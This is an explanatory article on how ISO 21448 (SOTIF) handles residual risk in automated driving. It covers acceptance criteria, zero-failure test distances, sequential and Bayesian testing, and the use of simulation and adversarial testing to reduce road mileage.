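# Simulation and Adversarial Testing as Evidence for Residual Risk under ISO 21448 (SOTIF)

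## What residual risk means in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is an international standard for road vehicles. It deals with accidents in which every part of the car works as designed, but the car still does something dangerous because the situation exceeds the limits of the design. The standard calls the absence of unreasonable risk from such limits the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first full edition in June 2022, replacing a preliminary specification from 2019. The main changes listed in the foreword include a wider scope, which covers all levels of driving automation, and a new clause on vehicles already in customers' hands (ISO, 2022). The standard applies to functions that need an understanding of their surroundings and get it from complex sensors and algorithms. It does not cover faults, cyberattacks, deliberate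 abuse or long-established systems such as airbags.

Residual risk is the "risk remaining after the deployment of safety measures". *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that ISO 21448 takes this definition from an older standard, ISO 26262. A manufacturer can list some of the situations that contribute to residual risk, but nobody has yet met or thought of others. The manufacturer has to argue that the risk from both kinds is acceptably low. The unknown situations cause most of the difficulty because engineers cannot write tests for them.

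ISO standards are voluntary, but regulators rely on ISO 21448. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) notes that UN Regulation 157, which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, requires assessors to be competent in the standard. Under a German ordinance on autonomous vehicles, compliance with the standard is sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

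A second edition of ISO 21448 is in preparation. ISO's catalogue entry for the 2022 edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, lists it as "to be revised", and *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, gives 14 October 2025 as the start of the work. In June 2026 the project was at the early stage of registration in the committee's programme, and the scope in its ISO catalogue entry, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, matched that of the 2022 edition. Manufacturers work to the 2022 text until the new edition appears.

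### How SOTIF differs from functional safety

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It applies to faults such as a corroded connector or a programming error that makes the software depart from its specification. It assumes that the specified function is safe and guards against deviations from it. ISO 21448 does not make that assumption. ISO acknowledges that a gap in the specification could be called a systematic fault, but treats it separately because it has different remedies, such as a better sensor, a lower maximum speed, or a ban on using the function in heavy rain. The causes ISO lists include a function's inability to perceive its environment correctly and a lack of robustness to changes in sensor input. ISO says these causes matter particularly for machine learning.

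The two standards also grade risk differently. Under ISO 26262, an engineer rates a hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from no injury (S0) to life-threatening injury with uncertain survival (S3). Exposure (E1 to E4) is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter. Controllability runs from generally controllable (C0) to difficult or impossible to control (C3). Together the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, or QM (quality management) if the risk is too low for any of these levels. ISO 21448 has no such levels. In the initial evaluation, the manufacturer checks only whether severity and controllability are both above zero. If a behaviour of the car could injure someone and the people involved could not generally prevent it, the manufacturer must set a criterion for the acceptable residual risk, regardless of exposure.

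A function can therefore look harmless under ISO 26262 and still need a SOTIF argument. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, analyses a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while they remain responsible for the car. The hazard was that the feature might switch itself on after the perception software misclassified an unsuitable road as suitable. This hazard was rated QM under ISO 26262 but, at S2 and C2, required an assessment of residual risk under ISO 21448. In the ISO 26262 table, that pair of ratings gives QM only at the two lowest grades of exposure, so much of the disagreement arises because ISO 21448 leaves out exposure. Abbaspour and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that the residual risk exceeded the acceptance criterion,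 so the case illustrates a difference between the two procedures and is not evidence that the feature is dangerous. Putze and colleagues see the simplification of leaving out exposure as a step backwards from ISO 26262 and complain that ISO gives no general reason why it should suffice.

### From a design limit to an injury

In a car with automatic emergency braking, a camera feeds a pedestrian detector, a neural network trained on labelled images, and the car brakes when the detector reports a person in its path. Two failures matter here. The car can brake when its path is clear, or it can fail to detect a pedestrian.

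ISO describes such failures as a causal chain. It begins with a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification (the designers never provided for some uncommon road sign) or a limit of technical performance (the sensor's range is too short). An insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition, a specific condition of the driving scenario, activates it. The vehicle then behaves hazardously, which creates a hazard, a potential source of harm. Harm means injury to people and excludes damage to property. A hazard leads to harm only in a scenario with certain other conditions, and the standard's diagrams label this combination a hazardous event. If nobody brings the event under control, people may get hurt.

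| Step | Braking for nothing | Missing a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The detector takes some pictures of people for people | The detector loses dark figures against a bright background |
| Triggering condition | A life-size figure on an advertisement at a bend | Low sun behind someone crossing the road |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car brakes hard on a clear road | The car does not brake |
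| Hazard | A sudden speed difference to any traffic behind | The car closes on the person at undiminished speed |
| Hazardous event | A van is following closely | The driver is looking away |
| Harm | Injuries in a rear-end collision | Injury or death of the pedestrian |

In ISO's example of a triggering condition, which is close to the left-hand column, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The numerical example in the standard's annex also concerns false braking only. The missed pedestrian is an omission, and Putze and colleagues stress that omissions make up an important share of hazardous behaviours. Omissions matter more at higher levels of automation, because a driverless car has nobody else to brake, whereas a missed detection in a car with an attentive driver leaves the pedestrian about as safe as in a car without the system.

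A driver who looks away from the road is committing what ISO 21448 calls indirect misuse. Looking away makes the car's hazardous behaviour harder to control but does not cause it, so it is not a triggering condition. Direct misuse can be a triggering condition, for example when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the car then does not respond to a stop sign.

ISO 21448 calls a wrong result from one element of the system an output insufficiency and reserves the term hazardous behaviour for the vehicle, so a detector error is not in itself hazardous behaviour. For example, if a car brakes only when its radar confirms what the camera reports, an advertisement that deceives the camera will not make the car brake unless the radar is also wrong. ISO 21448 calls it a multiple-point functional insufficiency when both sensors fall short together. But requiring agreement also makes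 the car more likely to miss a real obstacle, because an error in either sensor can prevent braking. Anyone who tests only the detector therefore has to show separately how its errors affect the car.

The probability of meeting the triggering condition, which ISO calls occurrence, is easy to confuse with exposure, the probability of being in a scenario where the hazard can do harm. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that Clause 6 of the standard requires a manufacturer who relies on low exposure to account for the statistical dependence between the two. In winter, for example, low sun coincides with the hours when people walk to work and school, so multiplying the yearly share of low sun by the yearly share of pedestrian crossings would underestimate how often they occur together.

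### Four groups of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios relevant to a function by whether they cause hazardous behaviour and whether they are known. An adult crossing the road in daylight is a known scenario that is not hazardous if the car brakes in every test. Low sun is a known hazardous scenario (area 2 in the standard's diagram) if engineers have seen the detector fail in it. Area 3 holds the unknown hazardous scenarios, so examples can be given only after they have been discovered. The remaining scenarios are those that nobody has examined but that the car would handle well. SOTIF work aims to make the risk from areas 2 and 3 acceptably low by changing the function to address known hazards and testing for unknown ones.

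The size of an area in the diagram represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose, as Reichenbächer and colleagues emphasise with reference to the standard's text. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe its consequences are. Suppose a car has 1,001 unknown hazardous scenarios, all equally severe. One occurs once in a million kilometres, and each of the other thousand occurs once in ten billion. Together, the thousand rare scenarios occur once in ten million kilometres, a tenth as often as the common one. A test team that found and removed 900 of the rare scenarios would eliminate about nine tenths of the unknown hazardous scenarios but reduce the risk by only about 8 per cent.

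The count is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on how finely the scenarios are divided. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, give the example of a car driving at 20 to 60 km/h and a pedestrian crossing at 2 to 6 km/h. Testers call a scenario defined by such ranges a logical scenario, and they fix the values to obtain concrete ones. This example contains 205 concrete scenarios in steps of 1 km/h and 16,441 in steps of 0.1 km/h, but the road is equally dangerous in both cases. Birkemeyer and colleagues also observe that the standard offers no metric for the number and probability of hazardous scenarios, although its goal is to make that set small.

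### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", so how low the risk must be is a value judgement. The acceptance criterion puts that judgement into a usable form, such as one accident per given number of kilometres. The validation target is the value a test must reach to support the claim that the car meets the criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a given length. Unlike the criterion, the target depends on the test method, and one criterion may need several targets, such as one for simulation and another for the road.

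ISO names four rationales from which a manufacturer may derive a criterion. Betschinske and colleagues describe the data each one calls for.

| Rationale | When the risk is acceptable | Typical data |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | The system prevents more harm than it causes | Analyses of the risk reduction the system achieves |
| GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*) | The system is overall at least as good as what it replaces or resembles | Market statistics, or the criteria of comparable established systems |
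| ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) | Further reduction would cost out of proportion to the gain | Studies of which further measures are feasible |
| Minimal endogenous mortality | The system adds no appreciable share to the lowest natural death rate of any age group | Mortality statistics |

The emergency-braking example in the standard's annex turns such reasoning into a number. It requires that the probability of unintended braking not exceed the probability of rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. The benchmark is the average distance between rear-end collisions, B = M/A, where M is the distance all vehicles travel in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. A safety factor can make the criterion stricter. Betschinske and colleagues read this as a positive risk balance and point to two simplifications. The example treats every unintended braking as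 a collision, which makes the benchmark cautious, but it also assumes that the system prevents every rear-end collision, which overstates the system's benefit.

Another calculation in the annex starts from harm and works back to behaviour. Putze and colleagues give it as

A_H = R_HB · P(E|HB) · P(C|E) · P(S|C)

A_H is the acceptable rate of a given harm, and R_HB is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. The other factors are the probabilities that the behaviour occurs in a scenario where it can cause harm, that nobody controls the event, and that the injury is of the given severity. Suppose, with invented numbers for the car that brakes for nothing, that society accepts one such injury per 100 million kilometres, that someone follows closely in one case out of ten, that one in ten of those drivers fails to stop, and that one in ten collisions injures somebody. The three probabilities multiply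 to one in a thousand. Dividing the acceptable injury rate by this product gives an acceptable rate of braking for nothing of once per 100,000 kilometres. The annex has a further formula for calculating from that rate the distance the car must drive without failure.

Putze and colleagues find three mistakes in the factorisation. Each probability should be conditional on all the earlier steps and not just on the last one. Several behaviours and scenarios can lead to the same harm, so their contributions have to be added. And the annex treats the probabilities as known from field data, as though they did not depend on the system. In the running example they plainly do, since a car that brakes harder leaves the van behind it less time. In place of the single product they propose an upper bound, a sum over all identified combinations of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous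 event E:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B|T) · P(E|B,T) · P(harm|E,B,T)

This corrects the calculation for known hazards, but only under the stated assumption that harm never arises from a combination missing from the list. That assumption rules out harm from unknown hazardous scenarios, which are by definition not on the list.

### Clause 10 and Clause 11

ISO divides the evaluation along the same line. For known scenarios, Clause 10 has the manufacturer verify the sensors, the planning algorithm and the actuators, and then the integrated vehicle. In the low-sun case, this could mean running the detector on images taken against the light and then driving the whole car towards a dummy at sunrise. Under Clause 10, the residual risk of a known hazardous scenario is acceptable if the scenario's probability complies with the validation targets. Reichenbächer and colleagues conclude from this that the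 manufacturer must know how often the scenario occurs. Clause 7 also demands that no known scenario pose an "unreasonable risk for specific road users". A detector that reliably missed people in wheelchairs would fail this condition even if such encounters were rare.

Clause 11 requires the manufacturer to show, "with sufficient confidence", that hazardous scenarios not yet identified pose no more risk than the acceptance criteria allow. Because these scenarios cannot be listed in advance, the evidence has to come from tests that could have encountered them. ISO therefore calls for the verification and validation activities as a whole to cover the possible scenarios representatively. Birkemeyer and colleagues count 16 methods that ISO suggests for evaluating residual risk. The recommended approaches to unknown scenarios include exploring real traffic, running long-term fleet tests, and searching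 by varying scenario parameters systematically or at random. Clause 13 adds field monitoring after release.

ISO 21448 does not prescribe how to generate the scenarios for such a search. Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles on scenario generation, all from before 2023, and concluded that the existing techniques did not produce scenarios that satisfy the standard. They assessed whether the scenarios covered the whole operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions the system is designed for), covered foreseeable misuse, and helped shrink the set of hazardous scenarios. Techniques based on recorded data or optimisation concentrated on the movements of other road users. This is a problem for a pedestrian detector, because its triggering conditions often involve light and weather.

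### Circular definitions and optional numbers

ISO 21448 defines the chain from insufficiency to harm less clearly than a summary suggests. Putze and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, traced how the standard's definitions build on one another and found that most of them depend on "hazardous behaviour", which neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines. The standard's diagrams present it as behaviour that functional insufficiencies cause and that may lead to a hazard. But ISO defines functional insufficiencies and hazards by reference to hazardous behaviour, so the explanation is circular. "Scenario" depends on "situation", which ISO leaves undefined, and "hazardous event" can be read in two ways. Strictly speaking, even SOTIF lacks a clear definition. Putze and colleagues remove the circularity by defining harm first, as injury to people, then a hazard as a potential source of harm,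 and then hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. The chain in the table above follows this reading.

Their other finding has larger practical consequences. The standard's binding sentences, those with "shall", appear only in the objectives at the head of each clause, and these are abstract. Clauses 6, 7 and 9, which govern hazard evaluation, the analysis of triggering conditions and the test strategy, do not require a manufacturer to quantify risk, so a fully qualitative evaluation is allowed. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the introductory Clause 4 does call for statistical testing against unknown scenarios, but Betschinske and colleagues do not count it among the normative clauses. The objective of Clause 11 specifies no confidence level. A manufacturer's choice of criterion can still make quantification necessary. The four rationales that ISO offers as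 examples are quantitative, and a manufacturer that promises to stay below a certain number of injuries per hour has to estimate that rate. Two companies can therefore both claim conformity, one with a statistical bound and the other with expert judgement, and a reader cannot tell from the claim alone which approach each company used.

### Three claims that a test may support

Road testing is slow and rarely produces the conditions that matter most, so manufacturers also test in simulation, running all or part of the driving software against a computer model of the vehicle, its sensors and the traffic. The scenarios may be based on real driving. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recreates recorded situations and generates thousands of variations on them, according to *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique* (2020).

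Falsification is a search for a scenario in which the system violates a stated requirement, for instance that the car must not brake hard on an empty road. Typically an algorithm runs a scenario, measures how close the car came to a violation, and uses the result to choose the next scenario. Adversarial testing is a broader term for any test in which an algorithm or a person chooses the conditions to make the system fail. Examples include altering the pixels of an image until the detector no longer reports the pedestrian, and walking in front of the car in a costume.

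Results from such tests can support different claims about residual risk. The weakest is that a particular failure exists. One reproducible run in which the car brakes for an advertisement is enough to show this, at least for the simulated car, however the tester found the advertisement. The scenario then moves from unknown to known, and Clause 10 applies to it.

To claim that the failure rate lies below some bound, the tester must know the exposure distribution, that is, how often each scenario occurs in real use, and must either sample from it or correct for having sampled differently. A falsification algorithm searches for failures, so the proportion of runs that fail depends on how well it searches as well as on the weakness of the car. If it produces 40 failures in 1,000 runs, this does not show that the car fails in 4 per cent of its encounters with pedestrians.

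Clause 11 in effect requires that the undiscovered hazards together carry little probability of harm, which is even harder to show. A search that finds no failures may mean that the car has few left. It may equally mean that the algorithm got stuck in one part of the parameter space, or that the requirement being tested was too lax to register a failure. And if the simulator cannot reproduce glare in a camera lens, no number of runs will reveal that the car fails to detect a pedestrian against a low sun.

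## How much failure-free driving would show that the risk is acceptable

Carmakers have traditionally addressed Clause 11 with a long test on public roads. A fleet of test cars drives a set distance, and if the hazardous behaviour never occurs, the carmaker concludes that it is rare enough. Ordinary traffic produces unknown scenarios about as often as customers will meet them, but the test requires a lot of driving, which is the main reason for wanting to replace some of it with simulation.

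### The zero-failure rule

Annex C of ISO 21448 contains a formula for the required failure-free distance. The annex is informative, so manufacturers need not follow it. Suppose that a car brakes without cause at a constant average rate of λ times per kilometre and that each occurrence is independent of the others. The number of occurrences over a distance d then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−λd).

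The tester wants to limit the chance of passing a car whose rate exceeds the accepted rate A. Among such cars, one that is only just too bad has the best chance of a clean drive, and for that car the probability is e^(−Ad). Setting this equal to a small probability α and solving for d gives the required distance:

d = −ln(α) / A

α is the significance level and 1 − α is the confidence level. If the accepted rate is one unjustified braking per 10 million kilometres and α is 0.05, then −ln(α) is about 3, so the car has to drive 30 million kilometres without a failure.

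The tester can also allow one failure. The example validation targets in ISO (2022) include one hazardous behaviour of a certain severity in a given number of parking manoeuvres. The probability of at most one failure is e^(−Ad)(1 + Ad), which drops to 0.05 at about 47 million kilometres. The table compares four such tests for the same accepted rate and gives the chance that a car better than required will pass.

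| Confidence | Failures allowed | Distance (million km) | Chance of passing at half the accepted rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of the accepted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0 | 10 | 61% | 90% |
| 95% | 0 | 30 | 22% | 74% |
| 99% | 0 | 46 | 10% | 63% |
| 95% | 1 | 47 | 31% | 92% |

A car that brakes unnecessarily at half the rate society accepts will fail the 30-million-kilometre test about four times out of five. Betschinske and colleagues make the same point in general terms: a high confidence level requires a longer test and a better car to pass it. For a similar distance, the manufacturer of a very good car would do better to allow one failure at 95 per cent confidence than none at 99 per cent.

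Betschinske and colleagues give the confidence level in the standard's own example as 67 per cent and add that raising it to 99 per cent multiplies the distance by 4.6. Starting from 67 per cent, however, the factor would be 4.2. The 67 is probably a slip for 63, which gives a factor of 4.6 and matches a note to the formula in ISO (2019), the preliminary specification that the standard replaced. According to that note, the distance at a confidence of 0.63 is one divided by the rate. At 63 per cent, a car right at the limit of what is acceptable still has a 37 per cent chance of passing, so a pass is weak support for a claim of safety.

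A car that passes a test at 95 per cent confidence can have a much lower than 95 per cent chance of being acceptable. Suppose manufacturers submit 100 designs to the 30-million-kilometre test, 90 of them just above the accepted rate and 10 at a tenth of it. On average, 4.5 of the unacceptable designs and 7.4 of the acceptable ones will pass, so about 38 per cent of the designs that pass are unacceptable. The test limits an unacceptable design's chance of passing to 5 per cent, but the proportion of passing designs that are unacceptable also depends on how many unacceptable ones were submitted.

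### The distances at fatality rates

False braking is comparatively frequent and usually hurts nobody. For deaths, the same formula gives distances that no test fleet can drive. If society accepted one death per 100 million kilometres, a manufacturer would need 300 million kilometres without a death for 95 per cent confidence. A hundred cars averaging 40 km/h day and night would take more than eight years to drive that far. An example by the functional-safety company exida, in Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024*, uses a tolerable rate of two in 100 million hours for one frequent type of motorway scenario. The formula then requires 150 million failure-free hours, or 17 years of continuous driving by a thousand cars.

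Kalra and Paddock ask in *Driving to safety* (2016) how many miles it would take to demonstrate the reliability of autonomous vehicles. Betschinske and colleagues cite that paper for the conclusion that the mileage target becomes infeasible if a manufacturer derives it for higher levels of automation in the same way as for driver assistance. Zhao, Robu and colleagues also call the mileage infeasible for predicting very low accident rates from road tests alone in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

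According to Betschinske and colleagues, a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, suggests about as much road testing for a car that drives itself with a person on standby as for today's cars with driver assistance. That amount does not follow from the formula, though it may be sensible. The self-driving car has to meet a stricter criterion, so testing it over the same distance gives a much lower confidence level unless other evidence makes up the difference.

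### What the rule assumes

The formula treats every kilometre as equivalent to every other, and test fleets can violate this in several ways.

Failures have to be independent. A fleet that covers 30 million kilometres by driving a 100-kilometre loop 300,000 times passes the same advertisements on each lap. If its cars handle them all correctly, most of the later laps add little information about advertisements on other roads.

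The test drive also has to be representative. Suppose the pedestrian detector fails only in low sun, which makes up 2 per cent of customers' driving but only 0.5 per cent of the test fleet's, because the fleet starts at nine in the morning. The fleet then meets failures at a quarter of the rate customers would, and 30 million failure-free kilometres give 53 per cent confidence instead of 95. An annex to ISO's 2019 specification shows how to plan for this, using an example table of driving conditions for an emergency braking system: 50 per cent by day, 35 by night and 15 at dusk, with 5 per cent of the driving in fog and 5 in snow. The figures are only illustrative (the weather shares add up to 97 per cent), and a manufacturer needs figures for its own market.

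Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues criticise the usual targets on similar grounds in *Aspects to consider while defining acceptance criteria and validation target* (2022). Manufacturers take an average number of crashes per mile from national statistics and convert it into a test distance, often without accounting for the operational design domain or for differences between drivers. The targets also do not specify a minimum set of scenarios that the driving must include, so a fleet could complete its distance without encountering a pedestrian at sunrise.

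Finally, the car has to stay the same throughout testing. Developers change the software as they test, and ISO expects the average distance between unintended behaviours to rise as they fix problems and fall when they add functions. Kilometres driven with an earlier version count only if the change did not affect the risk. Zhao and colleagues used software reliability growth models instead of assuming a constant failure rate. These models describe how failures become rarer as developers remove faults. They applied them to 51 months of data on human drivers taking over from Waymo's test cars.

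The failure count can also be wrong. Engineers may disagree about whether a particular braking event was justified. If the detector misses a pedestrian while the test driver is already braking, the miss may go unnoticed unless another sensor or a later review of the recording reveals it.

### Testing for the behaviour instead of the harm

The simplest way to reduce the distance is to account for hazardous behaviour that doesn't cause injury, as the Annex C factorisation given earlier does. If the accepted rate of harm is one per 10 million kilometres and the probabilities for exposure, lack of control and severity multiply to 0.01, the car can brake unnecessarily once per 100,000 kilometres and still meet that rate. The zero-failure distance at 95 per cent confidence then falls from 30 million to 300,000 kilometres, which a small fleet can drive in a few months.

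Simulation can supply part of that factor. An example in ISO's 2019 specification models two cars travelling in line at the same speed. The first brakes unnecessarily at up to 0.9 g, and the second driver reacts after a delay. The simulation runs many times at each speed, drawing the gap and the reaction time at random from known distributions, and records the share of runs that end in a collision. The distance to be driven at each speed limit is the average distance between rear-end collisions in traffic statistics multiplied by that share. The model needs only the motion of two cars and the behaviour of one driver, both of which engineers can measure, so it doesn't have to include camera images, glare or a neural network.

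The reduction is only as reliable as the three probabilities. If their product is really 0.03, a failure-free drive of 300,000 kilometres supports an injury rate three times as high as the manufacturer claims. Betschinske and colleagues note that the calculation includes no confidence levels for each probability. They consider this tolerable because many established benchmarks also lack them, but they would prefer to include them.

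The objections of Putze and colleagues to the factorisation affect the required distance. They give the case of an automated car following a lorry with sheets of ice on its roof. The car may fail to notice the ice and follow too closely, or it may see the ice fall and swerve dangerously. Both behaviours can end with the ice hitting the car. A manufacturer that allows each behaviour the whole accepted rate of harm has counted that rate twice. If it splits the rate equally and tests the behaviours separately, each test needs twice the distance, or 600,000 kilometres in the example above.

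In the lorry example, the probabilities also depend on the system. A car that can drive itself only when following another vehicle, or only in traffic jams, will have a lorry in front of it more often than a human driver would. Even a preference for motorways changes how often this happens. Exposure data from ordinary traffic would be wrong for such a car. Likewise, the chance that a following driver brakes in time must be estimated from cases of false braking at the relevant speeds and gaps, not from braking in general.

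The summed upper bound that Putze and colleagues propose allows for these dependencies, but the manufacturer must find an upper limit for each of its terms. The sum can also overstate the risk, because it counts an injury more than once when several combinations occur together. Subtracting the overlaps gives a tighter figure but requires further estimates.

### Measuring the trigger and the failure separately

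Annex C also contains a way of splitting the hazardous behaviour itself. A car can fail to detect a pedestrian only if a pedestrian is there, so

rate of missed pedestrians = rate of encounters × probability of a miss per encounter

Betschinske and colleagues trace the method, which the standard adopted, to work by Vaicenavicius and colleagues. A tester can estimate the two factors by different methods. If the limit on the encounter rate is wrong with probability at most α₁, and the limit on the miss probability is wrong with probability at most α₂, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most α₁ + α₂. The confidence in the product is therefore at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). For 95 per cent confidence overall, the tester can use 97.5 per cent for each factor.

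Suppose the accepted rate is one missed pedestrian per 10 million kilometres, and test cars meet 1,000 pedestrians in their path over 100,000 kilometres. With 97.5 per cent confidence, the true encounter rate is at most 1,064 per 100,000 kilometres. To stay within the accepted rate, the detector can then miss no more than about one pedestrian in 106,000. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 97.5 per cent confidence takes about 390,000 encounters without a miss.

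At one encounter per 100 kilometres, collecting those encounters on the road would take 39 million kilometres, more than the 30 million of the undivided test. The split saves driving only if the encounters can come from somewhere else, such as a test track, recordings from earlier cars or a simulator. A fleet can then quickly measure how often encounters occur on the road, while the tester uses the other source to look for the rare failures. But the tester has to show that the artificial or recorded encounters are as difficult as real ones and occur in the same mixture.

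Betschinske and colleagues ran into this problem in earlier work on false braking. They used false collision predictions as the trigger, since these occur more often than false braking itself, and estimated the probability that such a prediction makes the car brake. Simulations showed that estimating this probability from road data still required extra samples. They suggested feeding recordings from previous vehicle generations into the new software, but the manufacturer would have to show that false predictions have the same distribution in both datasets. No established method corrects the estimate if the distributions differ.

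Redundant sensors let testers divide the task further. If the car brakes only when camera and radar both report an obstacle, and each is wrong in one situation out of a thousand, independent errors would coincide once in a million. Testers could then check each sensor separately against the one-in-a-thousand rate. But if 1 per cent of the camera's errors share a cause with a radar error, the two coincide about once in 100,000 situations, ten times as often. Proving that the sensors are independent requires detailed knowledge of the system and may require joint testing, so redundancy reduces the total testing by less than these figures suggest.

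### Tests that need not start again after a failure

A car that brakes without justification even once, say at 29 million kilometres, fails the zero-failure test. If the tester then drives on to 47 million kilometres and applies the rule that allows one unjustified braking, the guarantee no longer holds, because a bad car gets two chances to pass. For a car just at the limit, the probability of passing rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent, and further extensions would raise it more.

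A sequential test lets the tester check the result continuously. The usual version, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, compares two hypothetical cars. One fails on average every 10 million kilometres, which is exactly the limit, and the other every 20 million. After any distance, the tester divides the probability of the record so far for the better car by its probability for the car at the limit. This likelihood ratio starts at 1, doubles with every 13.9 million failure-free kilometres, and halves with every failure.

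The tester passes the car when the ratio reaches 16 and fails it when the ratio drops to 0.21. These thresholds keep the probability of passing a car at the limit at or below 5 per cent, and the probability of failing the better car at or below about 20 per cent. Without failures, the ratio reaches 16 after four doublings, or 55 million kilometres. Each failure adds 13.9 million kilometres to the distance needed to pass, and three failures near the start fail the car.

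This is longer than the 30 million kilometres of the zero-failure test, but a car with half the accepted failure rate now passes about 80 per cent of the time instead of 22. If the tester sets the comparison at a much better car, with 100 million kilometres between failures, 31 million kilometres without a failure is enough, but each failure adds 26 million. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that the benefit is being able to continue after a failure, rather than a smaller minimum distance. For a version that makes decisions only when failures occur, they calculate that requiring less distance than the zero-failure test at 99 per cent confidence would mean accepting more than about a 92 per cent chance of rejecting the better car.

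The choice of the two reference cars also matters for safety. Betschinske and colleagues criticise a published proposal for driver-assistance systems that compares a just acceptable car with a worse one. This reduces the required distance, but an unacceptable car that falls between the two can pass more often than the stated error probability. Both reference cars have to be at least as good as the acceptance criterion.

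### Using what is known before the test

A manufacturer usually knows something about a car before it reaches the road. Bayesian statistics expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test result. The updated distribution gives the probability that the car's failure rate is below the limit, for example 95 per cent.

With a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, a failure-free test needs exactly the distance given by the zero-failure rule. Betschinske and colleagues trace the formula in ISO 21448 to a 1997 paper by Littlewood and Wright on stopping rules for safety-critical software, which used Bayesian reasoning with this prior. The same calculation explains a warning in ISO's 2019 specification about failures early in a test. One failure raises the total distance required from 30 million to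 47 million kilometres. If it occurs after 5 million, the car must drive another 42 million, which is more than a new test would require. A manufacturer that changes the software and resets the counter to zero assumes that the old failure is no evidence about the new version.

The required distance depends on the choice of prior. Berk (2017) developed a Bayesian test for sensors that perceive the car's surroundings, partly because engineers often misinterpret significance tests and partly because a Bayesian method makes it easier to account for correlated errors among several sensors. According to Betschinske and colleagues, that work used Jeffreys' prior, a common choice for expressing ignorance. For an accepted rate of one per 10 million kilometres, it reduces the failure-free distance at 95 per cent from 30 million to 19 million kilometres. The distance falls because Jeffreys' prior gives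 more weight than the flat prior to rates near zero, not because there is more evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues therefore recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted method for turning expert knowledge into a distribution.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use partial prior beliefs instead of a full prior distribution. Zhao and colleagues presented a variant for autonomous vehicles in 2019, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the approach to tests in which failures occur. The assessor states only the confidence θ that the car already meets an engineering goal and a lower limit on the failure rate that current technology could achieve. Of the many priors that fit these statements, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

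For a failure-free test, the least favourable prior has only two points. It places all the probability θ exactly at the engineering goal, the worst rate that still meets it, and the rest just above the acceptable limit, where a bad car would be hardest to tell from a good one. With a limit of one failure per 10 million kilometres and a goal ten times stricter, the distance for 95 per cent confidence works out as follows:

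| Confidence in the goal before the test (θ) | Failure-free distance needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57 million km |
| 50% | 33 million km |
| 90% | 8.3 million km |
| 95% | none |

The conservative step protects against an optimistically shaped prior, but not against an optimistic θ. An assessor who is already 95 per cent sure needs no road test, so the argument depends on the evidence for θ. According to the 2020 paper, failure-free operation in simulation would strengthen this confidence. Simulation can therefore enter the calculation through θ, but how far a given set of simulated runs should raise it is a matter of judgement. Raising θ from 50 to 90 per cent saves about 24 million kilometres of driving, so a manufacturer has a strong incentive to set it high.

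### Ten ways to reduce road testing

Betschinske and colleagues, from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, reviewed ten ways of reducing the distance. Continental funded the work. They rated each method on whether the saving can be calculated, how seriously the method threatens the validity of the result, whether engineers still lack anything they need to use it, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. They describe the ratings, given here in words, as subjective. "Good" for validity means few threats.

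| Approach | Saving can be calculated | Validity | Ready for use | Works from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the acceptance criterion | good | fair to good | good | good |
| Splitting the hazardous behaviour | good | fair to good | fair to good | poor to good |
| Redundancy and independence | good | fair | good | poor |
| Lower certainty requirements | good | poor | good | good |
| Sequential testing | good | fair | good | good |
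| Bayesian statistics | good | poor to good | poor to good | good |
| High-yield routes | poor to good | poor | poor | fair to good |
| Extreme value analysis | good | poor to good | fair | poor to good |
| Virtual road testing | good | fair | poor | poor |
| Scenario-based testing | fair to good | fair | fair | poor to good |

Only two approaches avoid a "poor" rating in every column, and neither removes the need to drive. Sequential testing hardly lowers the minimum distance, and splitting the acceptance criterion replaces kilometres with three probabilities that have to be measured. Betschinske and colleagues found no publication that advocates simply lowering the confidence level. They include this option for completeness and warn that it could look like negligence without a good justification.

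Testers can choose high-yield routes, where failures are likely, such as bends lined with advertisements. They then have to correct for the unusual route, possibly by importance sampling, which weights each result by how common its conditions are in normal driving. Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who had done this for road tests. The one safe way they see to reduce test driving through route choice is to leave out conditions in which the function is certain to be switched off. Extreme value analysis uses near misses to estimate the frequency of failures that have not yet happened, and in studies of collision rates it needed far less driving than the zero-failure test.

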